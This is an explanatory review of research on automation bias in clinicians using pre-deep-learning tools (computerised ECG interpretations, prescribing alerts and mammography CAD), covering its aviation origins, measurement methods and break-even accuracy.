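# Automation Bias in Computerized ECG Reading, Prescribing Alerts and Mammography Before Deep Learning

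## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the use of a computer's output in place of one's own careful search and judgement, so that the computer's errors become one's own. Psychologists studying airline pilots named it in the 1990s. Medical researchers took up the idea because doctors were also using clinical decision support, which is software that gives advice, warnings or diagnoses about a particular patient. This software is usually right, and clinicians who follow it usually do well. The researchers wanted to know what happens when it is wrong and the clinician is supposed to notice.

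Much of the early clinical evidence concerns ECG machines that print a diagnosis, prescribing programs that warn of errors, and programs that mark suspicious areas on breast X-rays. These systems work quite differently from one another, but all three were in use before deep learning, the machine-learning technique behind most current medical image software.

### Three tools that advise clinicians

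An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. A normal heartbeat produces a regular sequence on the tracing: a small bump as the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a sharp spike as the lower chambers activate (the QRS complex) and a broader wave as the lower chambers recover (the T wave). A standard recording shows this sequence in twelve views, or leads. The clinician uses the rate, rhythm, wave shapes and intervals between waves to infer, for example, whether the rhythm is abnormal or whether part of the heart muscle is short of blood.

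A rule-based program goes through similar steps in a fixed order. The algorithm that Philips (2022) describes for its own machines starts with ten seconds of signal from 12 to 16 leads. It checks the quality of the recording, looks for misplaced leads, detects pacemaker pulses, measures the beats in each lead and groups them by rate and shape. To turn such measurements into diagnostic statements, conventional programs apply predefined criteria to selected features of the waveform, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*. For example, if the interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex is longer than 200 milliseconds, the usual criterion gives "first-degree AV block", a delay in the signal between the upper and lower chambers. The machine prints that statement, called the computer interpretation, with the tracing, so a doctor can easily read the diagnosis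 before looking at the evidence for it.

Because of this design, a program that mistakes a muscle tremor for a P wave will apply a correct rule to a false measurement. It also has no access to the patient's symptoms and history. Computers interpret more than 100 million ECGs a year in the United States, according to Smulyan's *The Computerized ECG* (2018). Smulyan writes that the programs read most normal ECGs correctly. On abnormal ones they make errors about arrhythmias, pacemakers and heart attacks, and some of these errors are critical. Smulyan therefore wants a trained physician to review and correct every computer interpretation, a step known as over-reading. However, many of the people who use the printout are not heart specialists. They include practitioners in other fields and paramedical staff, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis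 of the electrocardiogram*.

When a doctor enters a drug and a dose, prescribing software checks the order for dangers, such as a harmful interaction with another drug, and displays an alert if it finds one. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system of this kind. Its alerts began with a general warning about the type of error and then gave the details. The user could remove the drug, or override the alert by typing in a reason and prescribing the drug anyway. A link to a standard drug reference let the user check whether the alert was right. When the program found nothing wrong, it displayed nothing, and a busy prescriber might well take that to mean the order was safe.

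The third tool, computer-aided detection (CAD), is used in breast cancer screening, where specialist readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. CAD places marks, called prompts, on areas of the image that may show disease. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain that the designers meant prompts only to draw the eye to places a reader might otherwise overlook. The reader still had to judge whether the marked area looked like cancer. Under the procedure, a reader who had already decided to recall a woman was also not supposed to reverse that decision after seeing the prompts. Used this way, CAD could help a reader find more cancers but should never cause anyone to miss one.

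Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a tool, or a clinician working with it, separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly left unflagged. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. A program that marks the cancer in 9 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it places no prompt on the mammograms of 594 of the 990 healthy women, its specificity is 60%. The reader then sees prompts on 405 mammograms, of which 9 show a cancer, and is right to dismiss nearly all of the prompts. A designer can usually raise the sensitivity only by accepting more false prompts, as Alberdi and colleagues point out, and readers spend time working out why each prompt is there.

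### The idea came from the cockpit

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported one of the founding experiments. Pilots in a flight simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Since that 25% erred without automated advice, the automated checklist accounts for at most the remaining 50 percentage points.

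In another simulation, of a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning display showed a false message about an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a real fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Because every pilot saw the false message, the result can't show how much of their behaviour the message caused. But the gap between what the pilots did and what they wrote is a good reason not to rely on what professionals say about their own checking.

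According to Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. They meant the use of automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers still disagree about whether people take this shortcut to save effort or because they trust the machine too much.

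Three years later, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) established the concept with an experiment that compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students, half of them with the aid, used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials. The aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

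The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these, while students who worked without one missed 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments plainly contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 81 or 82% of the time, when it announced 94% of events and its directives were correct 94% of the time.

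In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better on the monitoring task as a whole, but much worse on the part where the aid failed. Skitka's fuller account in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, gives their average as 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68 for students without the aid. The 1999 article's abstract could leave the impression that the aid did only harm, because it reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it.

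The field took the terms "omission error" and "commission error" from the two kinds of failure in this experiment. An omission error is missing a problem because the computer did not point it out, as when a mammogram reader passes over a cancer that CAD did not mark. A commission error is following wrong computer advice, as when a doctor accepts a printout that says "atrial fibrillation" and starts a blood thinner for a patient whose rhythm is normal. The distinction is clearest for tools that display nothing when they find nothing. An ECG machine prints a statement either way, so a doctor who misses a heart attack on a printout that says "normal ECG" has arguably made both errors.

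### Why a wrong answer does not prove bias

Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term automation bias only when evidence against the computer was available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments show a discrepancy, but is only misinformed if nothing contradicts the instruction. For the students in Skitka's experiment, the evidence was a needle in a red zone. In medicine the evidence is usually available too, in the tracing, the image or the drug reference, but reading it can take years of training, and some cases are too hard even for experts.

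A doctor who repeats a computer's wrong diagnosis may not have relied on the computer, because the same ambiguous feature may have caused both errors. Goddard raises this objection to the simplest measure in the literature, the percentage of wrong decisions that follow wrong advice. That percentage includes people who would have been wrong without the advice.

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for simulated patients. Every scenario contained one genuine prescribing error. In some scenarios, the decision support software failed to warn of that error and instead raised a false alert about a safe drug. Students missed the genuine error, an omission, in 77.8% of these scenarios and in 49.1% of those with no decision support. The faulty software accounts for the difference of 28.7 percentage points, and the students' limited knowledge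 of drugs presumably accounts for most of the rest. Students withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert but in only 7.4% of those without decision support, so the alert caused nearly all of these errors. Without the comparison to prescribing with no decision support, the two problems would have seemed about equally serious.

Researchers have three main ways of separating the computer's influence from the difficulty of the case.

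One way to measure automation bias is to compare clinicians' accuracy on the same cases with and without computer output. The comparison may be between two groups, as in Skitka's experiment, or within each person, as in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, where every student worked in every condition and scenarios were randomly assigned to conditions. If the cases are equally hard in both conditions, difficulty does not affect the comparison. The method also measures the benefit of correct advice. When the software warned correctly, the students missed the error in only 8.3% of scenarios.

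Accuracy figures alone cannot establish that people who did worse did so by following the computer. Alberdi and colleagues describe another possible cause. A CAD program with many false prompts takes up the reader's time and attention, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly and misses a cancer. This may happen even on a mammogram that the program has marked correctly, and even to a reader who thoroughly distrusts the program. It lowers accuracy just as uncritical reliance does, but would need a different remedy.

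One measure of automation bias compares how often people give the computer's wrong answer when they have seen its output and when they have not. People who have not seen the output can agree with the computer only by coincidence or because the case invites that mistake. For example, if 40% of doctors reach the program's wrong diagnosis when they read an ECG without the printout, and 55% do so with it, the printout accounts for only 15 of the 55 percentage points. Goddard describes ECG experiments with this design. This measure is closer to the meaning of a commission error than overall accuracy is, because it excludes doctors whom the printout merely confuses into making some other mistake.

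The measure suits tools that name a diagnosis. It is less useful for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, where the "advice" on a missed cancer is the absence of a mark, and agreeing with the computer means not recalling the woman. In that case, the measure reduces to the accuracy comparison.

Some studies measure automation bias by having clinicians answer each case before and after seeing the computer's advice. A change from a correct first answer to a wrong second one is called a harmful switch or, in some papers, a "negative consultation". Goddard considers this the clearest measure of automation bias. It counts only cases that the clinician first answered correctly without the advice, so it excludes those the clinician would have got wrong anyway.

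Asking for an answer before and after the advice also has weaknesses. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, and researchers cannot subtract those changes unless a control group simply answers twice. Goddard left harmful switches out of her pooled estimate because the studies lacked such a group. Committing to a first answer may also change the behaviour under study, since someone who has just written down a diagnosis has a reason to defend it. A doctor on a ward who glances at the computer's reading before the tracing has made no such commitment. The method could therefore understate the bias in ordinary use, or at least when the advice comes first.

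The measured rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios, with correct advice in 70% of them and wrong advice in 30%. Harmful switches occurred in 5.2% of all cases. Wrong advice can cause a harmful switch only when the doctor's first answer is right, and the doctors' first answers were right 50.4% of the time. If that held equally for the scenarios with wrong advice, only about 15% of all cases offered the opportunity, and the doctors gave up a correct answer in roughly a third of them. The 5.2% rate measures how often a clinic would see the error, while the rate of roughly a third measures how often wrong advice overturns a doctor's correct judgement.

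In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

### How accurate an aid has to be

None of these measures settles whether clinicians are better off with the tool. That depends on how often it is right, and a little algebra gives the threshold. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is correct. Correct advice raises users' accuracy by G percentage points over what they would achieve unaided on the same cases, and wrong advice lowers it by L points. The average change is

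pG − (1 − p)L

The aid helps on average when this is greater than zero, that is, when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It does not include the unaided accuracy itself. Cases the computer gets wrong may well be harder for people too, but the formula still holds as long as G and L each come from a comparison on the same cases.

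In an invented example, doctors are right 70% of the time unaided, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The gain from correct advice (G) is then 10 percentage points, the loss from wrong advice (L) is 30, and the break-even accuracy is 30/40, or 75%. Over 1,000 cases, an aid that is right 90% of the time adds 90 correct answers through good advice and removes 30 through bad advice, for a net gain of 60. The average does not show the 30 patients whom the doctors would have judged correctly without the computer.

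Skitka gives enough detail to do the same with real data. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, it increased correct responses by 11.18, or 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 events where it failed, it reduced them by 6.19, or about 52 points. The break-even accuracy is therefore roughly 80%. The aid was right on 88% of events, so the students who had it did better overall despite their errors. A modestly worse aid, right on 75% of events, would have left them worse off than no aid if they had used it the same way.

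That proviso matters because G and L describe behaviour, which can change with the quality of the tool. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier human-factors research in which highly accurate automation made people more prone to the bias. If so, L grows as p grows, and a break-even figure from an experiment with a mediocre aid will be too low for an excellent one. Experimenters also tend to make their aids fail more often than real products do, to get enough errors to count.

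The formula also treats every answer as equally important, just as a table of accuracy counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary repeat test as one wrong answer each. If a lost correct answer does c times as much harm as a gained one does good, L becomes cL and the threshold rises to cL / (G + cL). In the invented example, setting c to 3 raises the threshold from 75% to 90%, and the aid that had seemed clearly worth having only breaks even.

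Averaging over clinicians can also hide opposite effects on different readers. Earlier studies of CAD had concluded that on average it either helped readers or made no difference. In a case study, Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced the errors of some readers on some mammograms and increased those of others. The average effect would be zero if the prompts changed nobody's decision, but also if they led readers to ten cancers and away from ten others.

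## Experiments in which doctors read ECGs with wrong computer diagnoses

ECGs suit experiments on automation bias because an experimenter can print the same tracing with a correct computer interpretation, a false one, or none, and can ask cardiologists beforehand for the right answer. Several research groups have done this since the 1990s, mostly with doctors and once with paramedics. They broadly agree that a correct printout makes readers more accurate. Their estimates of how much a wrong one misleads readers vary a good deal, partly because they measured the effect in different ways.

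### Faster reading and copied mistakes

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, recruited 40 family physicians and general internists from clinics around Minneapolis and St Paul. Each doctor read ten short case descriptions, all based on real patient visits and accompanied by an ECG, and gave a diagnosis for each. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw the computer interpretations. The other half, the unaided control group, saw the same ECGs without them.

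Doctors with the printouts spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG and agreed more often with the clinical diagnosis from the original visit. Agreement improved most in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the printout named it. But these doctors were also more likely to agree with the printout when it was wrong. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) report in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* that the computer had misread the rhythm on two of the ECGs, and that only 24% of the doctors corrected one error and 10% the other. Some of the rest may have been unable to read those rhythms even without the printout, so the comparison with the control group is better evidence of the printout's influence.

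Two years later, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) reached a much more favorable conclusion in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*. They had 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs, arranged in 40 clinically matched pairs, with a computer interpretation for one ECG in each pair. With the computer interpretation, the cardiologists took 28% less time and came closer to an expert benchmark, and they did not report more diseases that were absent. Brailer and colleagues called the effect "demonstrably beneficial" and recommended combining person and machine.

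The two experiments agree on speed and average accuracy. Their conclusions differ because Hillson and colleagues also looked separately at the ECGs that the computer had misread, while the main result from Brailer and colleagues averages over right and wrong printouts. If a program is usually right, that average barely changes when doctors copy a few of its mistakes.

The readers also differed. A cardiologist can often see in seconds that a printout is wrong, while a family physician may sense a problem without being able to name the rhythm. The choice of ECGs probably helped too, since Brailer and colleagues found the largest benefits on tracings with many unambiguous diagnoses, where fixed rules work best.

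### Tsai's crossover experiment

In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti measured the benefit of correct computer interpretations and the harm of wrong ones in the same people. They gave 23 ECGs to 30 residents, qualified doctors training in internal medicine. According to Lindow and colleagues, the study used two equally difficult sets of ECGs, and one group of residents read set A without computer interpretations and set B with them, while another group did the reverse. Two cardiologists also read the ECGs and decided which computer interpretations were correct.

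This is a crossover design, in which every participant reads ECGs both with and without the printout, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Nobody read the same ECG twice, so memory of a first answer could not influence a second.

| | Without printout | With printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings when the computer was right | 53% | 68% | +15 points |
| Correct readings when the computer was wrong | 57% | 48% | −9 points (p = 0.131) |
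| Agreement with the computer's wrong reading | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33 points (p < 0.0001) |

In about a third of the unaided readings, doctors made the same mistake as the computer. The printout therefore accounts for only the other 33 percentage points, or roughly half, of their agreement with the wrong diagnosis.

The wrong printouts seem to have had a strong effect on one measure, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the printouts had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 5%. For the fall in accuracy it was about 13%, so chance remains a plausible explanation. This is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that wrong printouts are harmless. With only 30 residents and 23 ECGs, of which the computer misread only some, the experiment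 could easily have missed a real loss of this size.

Agreement with the computer rose far more than accuracy fell because a wrong printout can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose ten residents read an ECG unaided. Five get it right, three make the same mistake as the computer, and two make some other mistake. After seeing the printout, one of the five and both of the last two switch to the computer's diagnosis. Agreement with the computer doubles from three to six, but the number of correct answers falls only from five to four, because the last two were already wrong.

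Something else must have contributed in the real data. The residents with wrong printouts gave 48% correct readings and agreed with the computer 68% of the time. These percentages add up to 116%, so they can't be shares of the same set of answers. An ECG often has more than one finding, so a resident could presumably identify a true finding and repeat a false one from the printout on the same tracing. This would also raise agreement without lowering accuracy.

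So the agreement figures establish that wrong printouts changed what the residents wrote. How many correct diagnoses this cost is much less certain, and the uncertainty carries over into any estimate of how good the program has to be. With a gain (G) of 15 points and a loss (L) of 9, the break-even accuracy L / (G + L) is

9 / (15 + 9) = 0.375, or about 38%.

By this calculation, a program that was right on only four ECGs in ten would still have made these residents slightly more accurate on average. The same formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 80% for the aid in Skitka's flight task, where the students' accuracy fell far more when the aid failed.

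Setting a standard for ECG machines on that basis would be unwise. The 9-point loss might be zero, in which case any program would help, or it might be 18 points, which would raise the threshold to 55%. Weighting a lost correct reading three times as heavily as a gained one would raise the original threshold from 38% to 64%.

The gain also depends on which ECGs the program gets right. Unaided, Tsai's residents were wrong on 47% of the readings where the computer was right, and they did no worse where it was wrong, so they had plenty to gain. In other settings, people and programs tend to fail on the same tracings. *Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers* (Hakacova, Trägårdh and colleagues, 2012) compared two automated systems with clinicians who were not ECG experts. Where the clinicians had the rhythm wrong, one system was right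 only 28% of the time and the other 25%. If such clinicians misread 300 of 1,000 ECGs, a program like these could correct at most about 80 of them, even if the clinicians always accepted its reading when it was right. This overlap reduces the gain and raises the break-even accuracy, even if the program's overall accuracy is the same.

### The same reading but a different treatment

All these measures concern what a doctor reads in the tracing. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also studied the treatment decisions that follow and affect patients. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a brief case presentation and took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischemia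 (a shortage of blood to part of the heart muscle), while the others had no computer interpretation. The residents interpreted the ECG and chose a treatment.

The wrong printout made no significant difference to how the residents read the ECG (p = 0.62). However, 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through narrowed or blocked heart arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not (p = 0.01). Scoring only the readings would have missed this difference in treatment recommendations.

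One explanation is that the printout made residents more confident in a diagnosis they had reached themselves. Among those who read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% recommended revascularization when the computer agreed with them, compared with 25% when they had no printout. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and comes from a subset of an already small sample. The explanation is still plausible, and it is reasonable to act more decisively when a reliable source gives the same opinion. But here the computer was wrong, and residents could not tell that from its agreement with their own reading.

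The usual measures would miss this effect. The diagnosis doesn't change, so there is no harmful switch, and agreement with the computer stays about the same. Southern and Arnsten concluded that studies of readings alone will underestimate the effect on clinical decisions, but a single ECG is weak support for so general a claim. With a more obviously normal tracing, the wrong printout might not have affected treatment, and with a more ambiguous one, it might have changed the readings too. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat an unchanged diagnosis as proof that a wrong printout was harmless.

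### Paramedics, and the problem of counting readings

Paramedics often have to act on an ECG before a doctor sees the patient. The most urgent question is whether it shows a STEMI, a type of heart attack that raises a particular segment of the tracing and requires doctors to reopen an artery quickly. Pilbery, Teare and colleagues (2016), in *The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation*, tested British paramedics on this question through a website. Each paramedic saw 12 ECGs, for up to 60 seconds each. All the tracings showed either a STEMI or something that resembled one, and the computer had misread half of them. At least two weeks later the paramedics read the same 12 again, with the computer's message removed from the tracings that had carried it and added to those that had not.

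The 150 paramedics who finished both rounds produced 1,800 pairs of readings. A correct message raised their accuracy from 84% to 87%, and a wrong one lowered it from 77% to 71%. Half the messages were wrong, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from 80% without messages to 79% with them. The messages would have to be correct about 65% of the time to break even, a much higher threshold than for Tsai's residents, mainly because the paramedics were already so good at reading the ECGs the computer got right that they had little to gain.

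Because each paramedic read each ECG both with and without the computer's message, the results also show how inconsistent individual readers were. On the ECGs with wrong messages, paramedics were right without the message and wrong with it 128 times, and wrong without it and right with it 77 times. A wrong message can hardly have helped them, so most of those 77 changes must be ordinary inconsistency between two readings weeks apart. There is no reason to think that inconsistency runs in only one direction, so the difference of 51, out of 900 pairs, is a better estimate of the harm from wrong messages than the full 128.

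Pilbery and colleagues also criticise the statistics in earlier ECG studies. Standard tests assume that readings are independent, but readings by the same person tend to be alike, and so do readings of the same ECG. A hundred readings by one doctor are therefore much weaker evidence about doctors in general than one reading each by a hundred doctors. Researchers who ignore this clustering tend to get p-values that are too small.

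Without the correction, the benefit of correct messages looked significant in their own results, with an odds ratio of 1.51 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.14. (An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.) With it, the interval widened to between 0.84 and 4.91, which is compatible with no benefit. The harm from wrong messages remained significant after the correction, with an odds ratio of 0.58 and an interval from 0.41 to 0.81. This was a feasibility study that recruited volunteers largely through social media, and 41% of those who signed up dropped out. Even so, it provides firmer statistical evidence of lost accuracy than Tsai's experiment does.

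### Nine thousand readings by thirty doctors

The largest experiment with deliberately wrong diagnoses, by number of readings, took place at the University Hospital in Brno. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) had 30 junior doctors each read the same 100 ECGs three times, for a total of 9,000 readings. Half of the doctors were cardiology fellows, and the others were fellows in fields such as haematology, oncology and gastroenterology. All of them regularly worked shifts in the emergency department, where they had to read ECGs.

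The fellows read ECGs in three phases, four weeks apart. In one of the first two phases, the ECGs had no computer diagnosis. In the other, each ECG had a single diagnosis, which the fellows had to confirm or replace with their own. The researchers had deliberately made half of these diagnoses wrong. Half of the fellows started with the unaided phase and half with the single diagnoses. In the last phase, every ECG came with four possible diagnoses, one of them correct, and the fellows picked one. They didn't learn their results until the end.

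Cardiology fellows accepted the single diagnosis in 89.6% of cases when it was correct and 30.7% when it was wrong. The other doctors accepted it in 87.5% and 42.3% of cases, respectively. The difference between the groups in accepting wrong diagnoses was not significant (p = 0.13). It may reflect specialist training, but with 15 doctors in each group, a few unusually trusting or sceptical people could also produce it.

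These acceptance rates are well below the 67.7% among Tsai's residents. One likely reason is that the researchers in Brno made up the wrong diagnoses, whereas Tsai's came from a program's misreadings. A program tends to err where a tracing resembles something else, so its errors are plausible to a human reader too. An invented diagnosis may be easier to reject. The task may also have mattered, because the fellows had to explicitly confirm or dismiss the computer's diagnosis, which probably made them consider it more carefully than if they had only glanced at a printout.

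Cardiology fellows generally read the ECGs more accurately than doctors with less training, but the difference disappeared when the printout gave a correct diagnosis (p = 0.801). The less trained doctors' willingness to accept the computer's answer helped them in these cases, but it also makes them prone to error when the computer is wrong.

The fellows also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Cardiology fellows who answered correctly averaged 8.40 when the computer's diagnosis matched theirs and 7.76 when it contradicted theirs. The other fellows averaged 7.47 and 7.05. Doctors who rightly rejected a wrong diagnosis were thus slightly less confident than those whose correct answer the computer supported. On a ward, that doubt might lead to a useful second opinion or an unnecessary test.

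Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, reanalysed the 9,000 readings and found that doctors' confidence, already a poor guide to their accuracy, became a poorer one when the computer was wrong. In the original analysis, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 in both groups without computer diagnoses. With wrong diagnoses, it was 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. A hospital could not rely on doctors to flag the readings in which the computer had misled them, because they mostly feel as confident about those as about the rest.

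Bond and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and by 58.95% among the others when the diagnosis was wrong. The regression by Novotny and colleagues suggests that the drop from no diagnosis to a wrong one is much smaller. They give odds ratios for every condition except wrong diagnoses, which must therefore be the baseline. Compared with a wrong diagnosis, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no diagnosis and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. If accuracy had fallen by 43% from its unaided level, the odds ratio for no diagnosis would have to be at least 1.76.

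The regression adjusts for experience and confidence, so the two analyses need not match exactly. But the large drops make more sense as a comparison between correct and wrong diagnoses. Such a comparison combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and separating the two requires a control condition without computer diagnoses. Bond and colleagues also conclude that automation bias affects less expert doctors more. The difference in acceptance rates is consistent with this, but at p = 0.13 it is inconclusive.

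Fellows did better with four possible diagnoses than in any other condition except the one with a single correct diagnosis. Novotny and colleagues suggest that several options prevent a reader from fixing on one answer and encourage deliberate reasoning, and they recommend that manufacturers consider printing more than one diagnosis. Their experiment gives little support for this, because the phase with four diagnoses always came last, when the fellows were seeing the same 100 ECGs for the third time. The fellows had received no feedback, but they had already had two chances to think about each tracing, and Novotny and colleagues accept that they may have trained themselves to some extent.

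A more serious problem is that the correct answer was always among the four diagnoses. A fellow who guessed blindly would have been right a quarter of the time, and one who could rule out two options would have been right half the time. Writing a diagnosis from scratch is harder. An actual machine would also sometimes print four wrong diagnoses, which nobody in Brno faced. A fair test would put the four-diagnosis phase first for some of the doctors and leave the right answer off some of the lists.

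The fixed order of unaided reading followed by aided reading also weakens a much larger experiment. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, had 892 participants, from medical students to cardiology fellows, read 30 ECGs and then read the same 30 in a different sequence with computer interpretations. Accuracy improved by 15.1%, and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Both gains could come partly from having seen the tracings before. A control group that read the ECGs twice without computer interpretations would have shown the size of this effect.

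### From the experiment to the ward

In Brno the doctors had only the tracing, while a doctor on a ward also knows why the patient came in. A diagnosis of a massive heart attack should arouse suspicion if the patient feels well. *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* (2021) reports only a marginal overall gain in accuracy when medical students and residents had a short case description. Senior students and residents gained just 3 percentage points on rhythm problems. The missing history therefore probably explains little of the difficulty with rhythms, though it may matter more for heart attacks. A history also doesn't reliably protect a doctor from a wrong printout, since the doctors in Hillson's experiment had a history for every case.

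The high error rates in these experiments are a bigger problem. Novotny and Pilbery both used computer diagnoses that were wrong half the time. Lindow and colleagues found that 9% of computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter in Swedish primary care were wrong. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, a study of 159,630 ECGs, found that physicians changed about 30% of the computer's readings. That figure is only a rough estimate of the error rate, because some changes only affect wording and some errors go unnoticed.

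Frequent computer errors make an experiment exaggerate the total harm from computer diagnoses. If Pilbery's paramedics had responded the same way to messages that were right 90% of the time, the messages would have raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points instead of lowering it by 1. But frequent errors may also make readers warier than they would be with a more accurate machine, in which case the experiment understates how often a doctor will follow a rare mistake on the ward.

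Tsai, Southern and Novotny all tested doctors in training. Novotny and colleagues wanted to include consultants but could not spare the staff. In the study of 159,630 ECGs, the rate at which physicians changed the computer's readings did not steadily rise or fall with experience. It was 24.7% for physicians with less than 15 years of experience, 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. Experience might still protect against wrong printouts, because the groups read different ECGs and a higher rate of changes is not necessarily better.

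Doctors often say they pay the printout little attention. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications* (2024) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, most of whom did not trust current ECG programs. One called them "wildly inaccurate" and another "dangerous". Some had heard that they should ignore the computer's reading, and a few used it only to compare with their own. As with the pilots' questionnaire answers about false fire messages, this distrust does not prove that the printout has no influence. But the fellows in Brno had to respond to the computer's diagnosis, so their results may not apply to a doctor who actually reads the tracing first or never looks at the printout.

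## Experiments with diagnostic advice and prescribing software

Researchers have also studied how clinicians respond to programs that suggest diagnoses, assess skin lesions and recommend drugs. In each experiment, clinicians changed a fair number of their answers after seeing the computer's. Where the researchers recorded which answers were right, some of the changes were for the worse.

### Second opinions on difficult cases

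ILIAD and QMR (Quick Medical Reference) were diagnostic programs for internal medicine. A doctor entered a patient's findings, and the program produced a ranked list of possible diseases. ILIAD covered 920 diseases and estimated a probability for each one it listed. QMR covered 623 and used five-point scales to relate findings to diseases. Most evaluations of such programs measured only the quality of the lists. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, for example, tested ILIAD, QMR and two competitors on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had put together.

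Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, instead had clinicians use the programs. They recruited 216 people at three American medical centres, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted one of the two programs, and wrote a new list.

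The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and on 45.4% afterwards. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases (12.0% of the total), or about 20% of the roughly 1,170 they had first got wrong. They dropped it in 117 cases (6.0%), or about 15% of the 764 they had first got right. Students gained more than residents and faculty did, and QMR helped its users more than ILIAD did.

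Goddard describes the 117 harmful switches as cases in which clinicians replaced a correct diagnosis with the computer's wrong one. That is probably true of many of them, but the counts show only that the correct diagnosis was on the first list and missing from the second. No control group wrote two lists without a program, so clinicians may have made some of the changes, in either direction, because they reconsidered the case on their own.

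Consulting ILIAD or QMR also differs from reading a printout because the user decides which findings to enter. Two doctors with the same patient could get different lists of diagnoses, and a doctor who overlooked a finding would probably get a worse list. Some users in this experiment may therefore have followed bad advice that resulted from their own entries. The counts also don't separate cases in which the program listed the correct diagnosis from those in which it didn't, so they can't give a break-even accuracy.

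Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, studied only what physicians do when the computer's advice differs from their own judgment. They asked 52 volunteer dermatologists to rate how malignant each of 25 skin lesions looked in a photograph and to decide whether to cut it out. The dermatologists then saw the system's rating and recommendation and could revise their own. When the system's advice differed from theirs, they changed their diagnosis 24% of the time. They did so less often when they had been confident, and more experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to change.

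They were also as willing to accept a recommendation to leave a lesion alone as one to remove it. This is a little surprising, since leaving a melanoma in place is a much worse mistake than removing a harmless mole.

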